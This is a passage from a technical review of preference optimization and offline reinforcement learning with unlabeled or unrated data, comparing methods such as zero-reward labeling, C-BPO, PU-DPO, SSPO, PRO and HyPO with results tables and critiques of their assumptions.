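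*How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger counter-evidence. The researchers had a small log with rewards and a large one without, and they gave every action in the large log the lowest possible reward, zero. About 60% of the unlabeled data were successes, so most of the zeros were wrong. Training on both logs still gave an average success rate of 56.4% on four simulated tasks with doors and drawers, compared with 33.4% for training on the labeled log alone and 41.0% for filling in the missing rewards with a learned predictor. Using true rewards for all the data gave 59.4%.

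Their analysis weighs the bias from wrong rewards against the benefit of more data. The bias in their performance guarantee is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big[d_{\log}(s,a)-d_\pi(s,a)\big]\,\big(1-f(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a).$$

Here $d_{\log}$ and $d_\pi$ are the frequencies of action $a$ in state $s$ in the combined log and under the learned policy, $f$ is the fraction of the log's records of that action that are labeled, $r$ is the true reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. If $f$ is the same everywhere, the zeros multiply every average reward by $f$ and don't change how policies rank. This is the SCAR result with $f$ in place of $c$.

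Extra data reduces the sampling error, which falls with the square root of the amount of data and is proportional to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. In a long task with $\gamma = 0.99$, that factor is 9,900, while the bias is multiplied by only 100, so extra data can reduce the total error even when many of its rewards are wrong.

Yu and colleagues tested the conditions on a simulated hopping robot, with 10,000 labeled steps and about a million unlabeled ones. An expert scores roughly 100 on this task.

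| Labeled data | Unlabeled data | Labeled data only | Zero reward | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

Zero reward hurt performance in two cases. With expert labeled data and medium-quality unlabeled data, true rewards gave the same low score, so the added data caused the harm rather than the zero rewards. With medium-quality labeled data and random unlabeled data, true rewards helped and zero rewards hurt, so the incorrect rewards caused the harm. The amount of data also mattered. With random labeled data and only 10,000 unlabeled expert steps, zero reward scored 10.0, compared with 71.9 for true rewards.

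Yu and colleagues also warn that a policy trained on learned rewards will favor actions whose reward the predictor overestimates, whereas a reward of zero is never an overestimate. But more labels made the predictor competitive. With 20,000 labeled expert steps instead of 10,000, and medium-quality unlabeled data, it scored 96.7 against 99.2 for zeros. Later theoretical work, such as *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses an estimated reward for the unlabeled data.

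### Why zero reward is milder than rejection

Surprisingly, unlabeled expert data helped most in these experiments, although its zero labels were the most often wrong. Yu and colleagues varied the share of successes in the unlabeled data on the door and drawer tasks. The average success rate was 21.4% when 5% of the data were successes, 54.3% at 50% and 57.4% at 90%. Adding false labels didn't lower performance, because each one came with an example of good behavior.

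The learning algorithm explains this. Offline methods keep the policy close to the logged actions, whatever their reward, because they can't test new ones. The policy therefore still stays close to a successful action that has a reward of zero. ORIL similarly trains the policy to imitate logged actions that look better than its own choice and ignore the others. In these methods, a false label wastes a good example at worst, or changes which good example the policy follows.

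SPIN and DPO push the policy away from the rejected text, so if a good answer is wrongly labeled as rejected, they train the policy against it. The offline results are therefore weak evidence for rejecting a language model's samples.

The benefit of more data is also smaller for language models. Extra data reduce sampling error by showing where actions lead, but when a single response ends the task, there are no future rewards, so $\gamma = 0$ and the sampling-error term is already zero. An agent that takes hundreds of steps is more like the robots, because an unrewarded step can still gain value from the success it leads to.

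Even in robotics, zero reward worked poorly when nearly all the unlabeled data were good. On the door-closing task, where 99% of the unlabeled data were successes, zero reward led to a 12% success rate, with large variation between runs, while a learned reward led to 99%.

### When rejecting samples is safe

Automatic rejection is safest at the start of training, when the reference answers come from a much stronger source and few of the model's samples are good. It can remain harmless until the model matches the reference, if matching is the goal. For example, a company may want a small model to reproduce a larger one's answers or to follow a fixed house style. The false labels then cancel on average, and the remaining dangers are overshooting and memorization.

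The same procedure becomes harmful when the developer wants the model to surpass its references. As training succeeds, more of the model's samples are good, so labeling them all as rejected becomes less accurate. Drawing fresh samples every round keeps the negatives relevant to the current model, but it doesn't solve this problem because each new batch contains more good answers.

A developer can find out when to stop using samples as the rejected side by having people compare a random set of new samples with their references, without knowing which is which. As in the earlier audit of unrated responses, about 200 pairs are enough for a rough estimate. Once the samples win about half of the comparisons, an answer's origin no longer indicates whether it is the better one, and the developer needs actual preference judgments or a loss that allows for good samples. The check is worth repeating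 for each kind of prompt, since a model may surpass its references on arithmetic long before it does on medical advice.

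## How can unrated responses enter preference optimization without being called bad?

A training loss can use unrated responses without marking them all as rejected. It can subtract the expected contribution of the good ones, give each response a label predicted by a model, rank the responses against a trusted answer, or use them only to limit how far the policy drifts from its starting point. The experiments use different models, data and measures, so their scores can't be compared across methods.

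### Subtracting what other people's texts share with the user's

Ma and colleagues' C-BPO trains a model to write like a particular person. It uses that person's past texts as positive examples and an equal number of texts by other people as unlabeled data. Treating the other people's texts as bad would penalize features both sets share, such as correct grammar or a headline that fits its article.

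The loss builds on BCO. Let $z = r_\theta(x,a) - \delta$ be the implicit reward minus BCO's threshold $\delta$, and let $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$. If other people's texts are used as the bad set, BCO's two terms (without its prompt weights) are $\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[\ell(z)]$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}[\ell(-z)]$.

Now suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the other texts is distributed like the user's own. The PU decomposition gives the loss on the remaining, truly different texts, and C-BPO puts that in place of the second term:

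$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[\ell(z)] + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max\Big\{0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}[\ell(-z)] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[\ell(-z)]\Big\}.$$

The floor at zero is the one that nnPU uses against memorization.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on five writing tasks with Mistral-7B. Training for each user began with a model that had learned the task from other people's data. The table shows ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the user's own text. CoPE is a DPO method that builds its rejected texts by sampling from the model.

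| Task | Starting model | Plain fine-tuning | KTO | BCO | CoPE | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.357 | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.392 | 0.398 |
| Reviews | 0.289 | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.335 | 0.353 |
| Forum posts | 0.253 | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.281 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 0.200 | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.205 | 0.215 |
| Paper titles | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.519 | 0.539 |

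KTO and BCO, which counted the other texts as bad, scored below plain fine-tuning on all five tasks, and below the starting model on headlines and titles. The pattern is less consistent in ROUGE-L, which also accounts for word order. On abstracts, KTO had a ROUGE-L score of 0.229 and BCO 0.231, compared with 0.218 for plain fine-tuning.

Without a correction, BCO can make features shared by both sets less likely. In theory, if a kind of text is equally common in both, the two terms push its score up and down equally hard at $z = 0$, so the score stays there. But the implicit reward then equals $\delta$, and if $\delta$ is negative, the text is less likely than it was under the starting model. Ma and colleagues looked for this effect in a group of users with similar habits. After BCO trained the model for one of them, the model gave the others' texts a clearly lower probability, and C-BPO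 reduced this drop.

Part of C-BPO's advantage may have a simpler explanation. Since $\ell(z) - \ell(-z) = -z$, setting $\alpha = 0.5$ turns the loss (as long as the floor is inactive) into

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[z] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}[\ell(-z)].$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the user's texts, scaled by $\beta$. BCO's pull towards a user's text weakens once the text has a high score, but C-BPO's pull continues. Comparing C-BPO with BCO plus a fine-tuning term would show how much of the gain comes from continued imitation and how much from removing false negatives.

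$\alpha$ is also hard to interpret. In a log of rated and unrated outputs, it is the share of good responses, which people can check by rating a random sample. Here the user wrote none of the other texts, so the mixture is not literal. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and reinterpret $\alpha$ as a coefficient for how much the preferences overlap. To estimate it, they train a classifier to separate the user's texts from the others, then divide its average score on the other texts by its average score on held-out texts by the user.

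This estimate can be too high for the formula. Suppose that 80% of a user's reviews are informal, compared with 40% of other people's. At most half of the other people's reviews could be distributed like the user's, since a larger share would require more informal reviews than there are. A perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of the user's and other people's reviews gives informal reviews a score of 0.67 and formal ones 0.25, so the estimate is 0.71. Like the inflated class prior discussed earlier, such a value would let training raise the scores of informal reviews without limit if there were no floor.

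In the experiments, the estimated $\alpha$ was close to the best value when the other users were chosen at random. The best $\alpha$ was higher when the other users' texts resembled the user's and lower when they differed.

### Subtracting unreported findings

The mixture assumption fits Kobayashi and colleagues' work on X-ray reports better, because a finding left out of a report may still be present. Two radiologists reviewed chest X-rays from an existing collection, and the researchers counted a finding as present if either radiologist saw it. The original reports had left out 14 of 32 enlarged hearts and 16 of 142 cases of fluid around the lungs.

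For each image, an editing model writes two versions of a report, one that mentions a given finding and one that omits it. Let $z$ be the implicit reward of the version that mentions the finding minus that of the version that omits it. Kobayashi and colleagues' PU-DPO applies the unbiased PU risk to $z$, with all images as the pool and those whose original reports mention the finding as the known positives. DPO would instead prefer the omission whenever the original report lacks the finding.

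In a controlled test, the researchers deleted findings at random from up to 30% of the positive reports. The DPO model missed more findings as more reports were altered. PU-DPO, which was given the correct $\alpha$, still detected about 76% of findings at the 30% rate, without many more false alarms. A version of DPO designed for noisy preferences also missed many findings. It gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, which only helps if the wrongly labeled pairs already have a high loss.

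PU-DPO recovered more of the omitted findings than DPO overall on 500 real images judged by five radiologists, although Kobayashi and colleagues caution that the sample is too small for firm conclusions. PU-DPO did not help with enlarged hearts. Reported and unreported cases of enlarged hearts looked systematically different in a statistical test, which violates the SCAR assumption.

### Pseudo-labels from a reward threshold

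In SSPO, Lee and colleagues' pseudo-labeling method, the reward is

$$r(x,a) = \frac{\beta}{|a|}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x),$$

which is the policy's own average log-probability per token, multiplied by $\beta$. SSPO estimates the distribution of this reward among the winners and the losers of the rated pairs. It then picks the threshold $t$ with the lowest estimated chance of a mistake:

$$\Pr(\text{win})\,\Pr(r<t\mid \text{win}) + \Pr(\text{lose})\,\Pr(r>t\mid \text{lose}).$$

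Training then treats each unpaired response as the winner or loser against an imaginary response whose reward is exactly $t$.

The total loss is $\gamma L_{\text{pairs}} + (1-\gamma)L_{\text{unpaired}}$. The weight $\gamma$ starts at 1 so that early training relies on the rated pairs. It then decays exponentially to a minimum equal to the pairs' share of the data. With 611 pairs and 20,786 unpaired responses, that minimum is 2.9%.

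Those 611 pairs were 1% of UltraFeedback. The unpaired responses came from UltraChat, a set of dialogues written by OpenAI models, so the policy did not generate them. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a fixed reference answer, and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers.

| Model | Share of UltraFeedback | DPO | Best rival | SSPO |
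|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1% | 17.0% | 18.2% | 26.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 10% | 18.0% | 19.1% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10% | 13.0% | 16.7% | 20.7% |

The gain for Mistral is large, but SSPO did not beat the best competing method with Llama-3 and 1% of the pairs. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the two methods scored about the same with both models. The schedule contributed little. Fixing $\gamma$ at 0.5 lowered Mistral's result from 26.7% to 26.0% with 1% of the pairs, and from 30.0% to 29.3% with 10%.

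SSPO also needs an assumed share of good responses. It multiplies the loss on each pseudo-winner by that share and the loss on each pseudo-loser by one minus that share. With Mistral and 10% of the pairs, the win rate was 30.0% at an assumed share of 0.5, 25.6% at 0.1 and 25.7% at 0.9. Even the two worse settings beat every competing method. UltraChat's answers are probably mostly good, so the true share may well be closer to 0.9 than to 0.5. The best setting therefore seems to reflect a useful balance between pseudo-winners and pseudo-losers rather than the true share, so a developer could not find it by auditing the data.

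Lee and colleagues prove that a good threshold exists if the rewards of winners and losers are far enough apart. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, one threshold then separates every winner in the $n$ rated pairs from every loser. If both groups have normally distributed rewards with the same standard deviation, the condition requires the two means to be

$$2\sqrt{2\ln(2n/\varepsilon)}$$

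standard deviations apart. For 611 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is 9.0 standard deviations. By comparison, a reward that ranks a random winner above a random loser 75% of the time has a gap of about 0.95, and even the best threshold would then mislabel 32% of responses. The theorem also covers only the rated pairs, not the UltraChat answers that SSPO has to label. Lee and colleagues describe it as a conceptual foundation.

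### When a model confirms its own errors

SSPO's reward can be self-confirming, because a text that already has a high probability under the policy tends to score above the threshold, and training then raises its probability further. Lee and colleagues started from models already trained on UltraChat, which probably raised the scores of the unpaired answers from the beginning.

They argue that the schedule prevents early mistakes from growing, and show that the rewards of winners and losers separate during training on business data. The separation is weak evidence that the pseudo-labels are right, because training on the rated pairs is already meant to push those rewards apart.

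One of their small tests shows the risk more clearly. GPT-2 had to learn to prefer the shortest of ten words over the longest. With 10 rated pairs, half of them deliberately reversed, SSPO reached 75.7% accuracy. Lee and colleagues count this as robustness to noise, but labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about which word is preferable. The accuracy must have come from something else, perhaps GPT-2's existing tendency to assign higher probability to short words. If the correct rule had been to prefer long words, the same tendency would have led to the wrong answer. With 100 rated pairs, half of them again reversed, accuracy fell to 56.3%.

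Giving uncertain labels less weight can limit the damage. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, train a small model on some human comparisons and use it to label the remaining pairs for a larger model. If the small model's scores for two responses differ by $d$, the pair gets the weight

$$2\sigma(d) - 1.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(d)$ is the chance that the label is right. A label with a 50% chance of being right therefore gets a weight of 0, one with a 75% chance gets 0.5, and one with a 95% chance gets 0.9.

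On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, this method scored 70.3% with a fifth of the human labels, while DPO scored 69.7% with all of them. The score is how often a separate reward model rates the trained policy's response above its starting model's. These are single runs, and other comparisons in the paper vary by more than 0.6 points. With 30% of the human labels, the method trailed full human labels by 2.0 points for one pair of models and led by 2.5 for another. The starting models also differed, because each had first imitated the responses its own annotator chose, and a weaker starting model could make the later improvement look larger.

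The small models agreed with the human labels on only about 64% of the pairs, so it is impressive that their labels worked. But confidence weights only help with mistakes that the annotator makes with low confidence. If a small model favors longer answers with high confidence, the resulting errors get nearly full weight, and the reward model used for evaluation may have the same bias.

*Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive–Unlabeled Learning* (2026) applies PU learning to preference judgments. Pairs with a human preference count as known positives, and pairs judged only by a model count as unlabeled, since the model may have ordered them wrongly. The method requires some human judgments, which a developer also needs to detect errors the model makes confidently.

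### Ranking samples against one trusted answer

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid good and bad labels altogether in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*. They train a small student model for organizations that can query a larger teacher model only once per prompt. The student first learns to imitate the teacher's answers. It then samples $K$ responses to each prompt and scores them itself, using the teacher's answer as an example of a good response.

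Let $u_k$ be the student's score for its own response $k$, and $u^*$ its score for the teacher's answer. The margin $m_k = u_k - u^*$ determines the share of probability that the response should have within the group:

$$D_k = \frac{\sigma(\kappa m_k)\,e^{m_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sigma(\kappa m_j)\,e^{m_j/\tau}}.$$

The constants $\kappa$ and $\tau$ control how strongly the shares favor the best responses. Training adjusts the student so that its relative probabilities for the $K$ responses match these shares, and penalizes it for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

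With $\kappa = \tau = 1$, four responses with margins of 1, 0, −1 and −2 get shares of 76%, 19%, 4% and 1%. If all four had the same margin, each would get 25%, whether they were all excellent or all poor. The method therefore never has to label a good response as bad, but it also can't mark a whole group as bad.

The teacher's score $u^*$ affects only the sigmoid, which sharpens the differences among responses that score below the teacher's answer. Elsewhere, subtracting $u^*$ multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The method has no class prior and does not subtract the contribution of hidden positives, so it is only loosely connected to PU learning.

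Kou and colleagues had a judge model compare the students' answers with GPT-4o's. The table shows length-controlled win rates for Qwen2.5-7B on the four text tasks.

| Training after imitation | Writing, task 1 | Writing, task 2 | Counting and probability | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 48.7% | 48.7% | 58.3% |
| DPO, teacher's answer preferred, student's sample rejected | 44.7% | 43.2% | 45.2% | 44.2% |
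| DPO, pairs from the student's own ranking | 41.7% | 47.2% | 49.2% | 59.8% |
| Soft ranking | 55.3% | 54.3% | 57.3% | 70.9% |

Compared with fine-tuning, counting the student's sample as rejected lowered the win rate on all four tasks, by 14 points on geometry. These results contradict Kou and colleagues' claim that every preference-based method brought clear gains over fine-tuning. With Llama-3-8B, rejecting the sample did raise the win rate on one of the writing tasks, from 37.2% to 48.2%.

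Soft ranking depends on how accurately the student scores its own responses. Kou and colleagues prove that the shares preserve the order of the student's scores and concentrate on the highest ones, but this doesn't help if the scores are wrong. In another of their tests, a reinforcement-learning method used similar self-assigned scores directly as rewards. On multiple-choice questions about images, its win rate with the LLaVA-7B model was 9.0%, compared with 13.1% for fine-tuning alone.

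Access to the teacher's answer should help most in mathematics, where the student can compare final results. In creative writing, the student may reward responses merely for resembling the teacher's. The mathematics results would be more convincing if they were reported as the share of correct solutions, since these problems have definite answers and a judge's preference can also reflect style.

### Unrated responses as ties

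A loss can also include unrated responses without any estimate of their quality. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, show that the DPO loss has two separate parts. Let $z$ be the difference between the implicit rewards of two responses, and $p$ the chance that people prefer the first. Since $\log\sigma(z) - \log\sigma(-z) = z$,

$$-p\log\sigma(z) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-z) = -\big(p-\tfrac12\big)z + \Big[-\tfrac12\log\sigma(z) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-z)\Big].$$

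The first term, which Guo and colleagues call the optimizer, moves the policy towards the preferred response. The bracketed term, the regularizer, does not contain $p$, so it needs no human judgment. It equals the DPO loss for a tie and is lowest at $z = 0$, so it keeps the policy near its starting point.

Standard DPO computes both parts only on the rated pairs, so it doesn't constrain the probabilities of other responses. Suppose a model starts with equal probabilities for responses A, B and C. People prefer A to B, and nobody has rated C. The table compares two policies that DPO could produce, with $\beta = 1$.

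| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss on A and B | Tie penalty on pairs with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate change | 60% | 6.7% | 33.3% | 0.105 | 1.72 |
| Drift to C | 9% | 1% | 90% | 0.105 | 3.51 |

A is nine times as likely as B under both policies, so the DPO loss is the same. But the second policy rarely writes A, the answer people preferred, and mostly writes C, which nobody has checked. Adding the tie penalty for C gives the first policy a clearly lower loss.

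Guo and colleagues prove that the full regularizer prevents this kind of drift. At the optimum, if one exists, every unrated response has the same ratio of new to old probability. The ratio is higher for responses with above-average feedback and lower for those with below-average feedback. These ratios average 1 under the starting model, so the response with the highest ratio can't have lost probability the way A did in the second policy.

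Computing a penalty for every possible response is infeasible, so PRO, a method by Guo and colleagues, groups all unrated responses into a single "hyper response". Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the rated responses, so training requires no extra samples and never processes the text of an unrated response. Any particular long answer has a tiny probability, so the hyper response has a probability close to 1 both before and after training. Its implicit reward therefore stays close to 0, and in practice the penalty keeps the implicit reward of each rated response from moving too far from 0.

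On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B trained with UltraFeedback comparisons had a length-controlled win rate of 20.2% using PRO and 18.4% using DPO. With good-or-bad marks instead of comparisons, the win rate was 20.5% using PRO and 17.4% using KTO. In a separate test with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, KTO's average response length grew from 114 to 236 units and its win rate fell by almost 7 points, while PRO's length and win rate stayed nearly constant.

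The regularizer's strength matters a great deal when feedback is unbalanced. Guo and colleagues removed 99% of the desired responses from Anthropic's data. With the regularizer at its initial strength of 2.5, PRO won 5.6% of comparisons against the dataset's preferred responses, while KTO won 22.6%. Both models produced repetitive or meaningless text. Raising the strength to 17.5 increased PRO's win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% it reached with the full dataset. A developer would need a reliable test set to find such a value.

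PRO also can't learn from approvals alone. For good-or-bad marks, its optimizer scores each response by its mark minus the average mark. If every mark is an approval, all the scores are zero and only the regularizer is left. The 80 approvals in the 1,000-response example would have no effect without some complaints.

### Fresh samples as a measure of drift

A developer can also limit drift by sampling from the policy during training. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) introduced a method called HyPO, whose objective *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) writes as

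$$L_{\text{HyPO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Training computes the DPO loss from the rated pairs and estimates the divergence from fresh, unrated samples from the current policy. The estimate is the average difference between a sample's log-probability under the current policy and under the starting model. In the example with A, B and C, the divergence is 0.25 for the moderate change and 0.74 for the drift to C. The estimate detects the drift because the drifted policy writes C 90% of the time, so most of the samples are C.

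The argument for this design concerns *coverage*, the share of a policy's possible responses that the rated data include. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, offline methods such as DPO are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data cover all of these responses, while reinforcement learning with fresh samples needs only partial coverage. HyPO gets part of this benefit without needing ratings for the new samples.

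Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, use fresh samples only to adjust the size of each training step. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks which ones make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. It combines the results into a direction for the update. If the samples show an average drift of $d$ per token, the step size is

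$$\frac{\eta}{1+\rho\,\max\{d-d_0,\,0\}},$$

where $\eta$ is the normal step size, $d_0$ is the drift that the developer tolerates and $\rho$ is the strength of the brake. With $\rho = 10$, a drift of 0.1 above the limit halves the step.

This brake slows further drift but does not move the policy back toward the starting model. Chen and colleagues prove that an idealized version stays within a fixed divergence from the starting model, because it rejects any update that would cross the limit. They acknowledge that the proof does not cover the practical version, which never rejects an update for drifting too far.

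HyPO and ComPO don't assign the unrated samples a quality, so they can neither mislabel a hidden positive nor benefit from one. HyPO's penalty discourages the policy from writing C too often, and would do so just as strongly if C were the best of the three answers.
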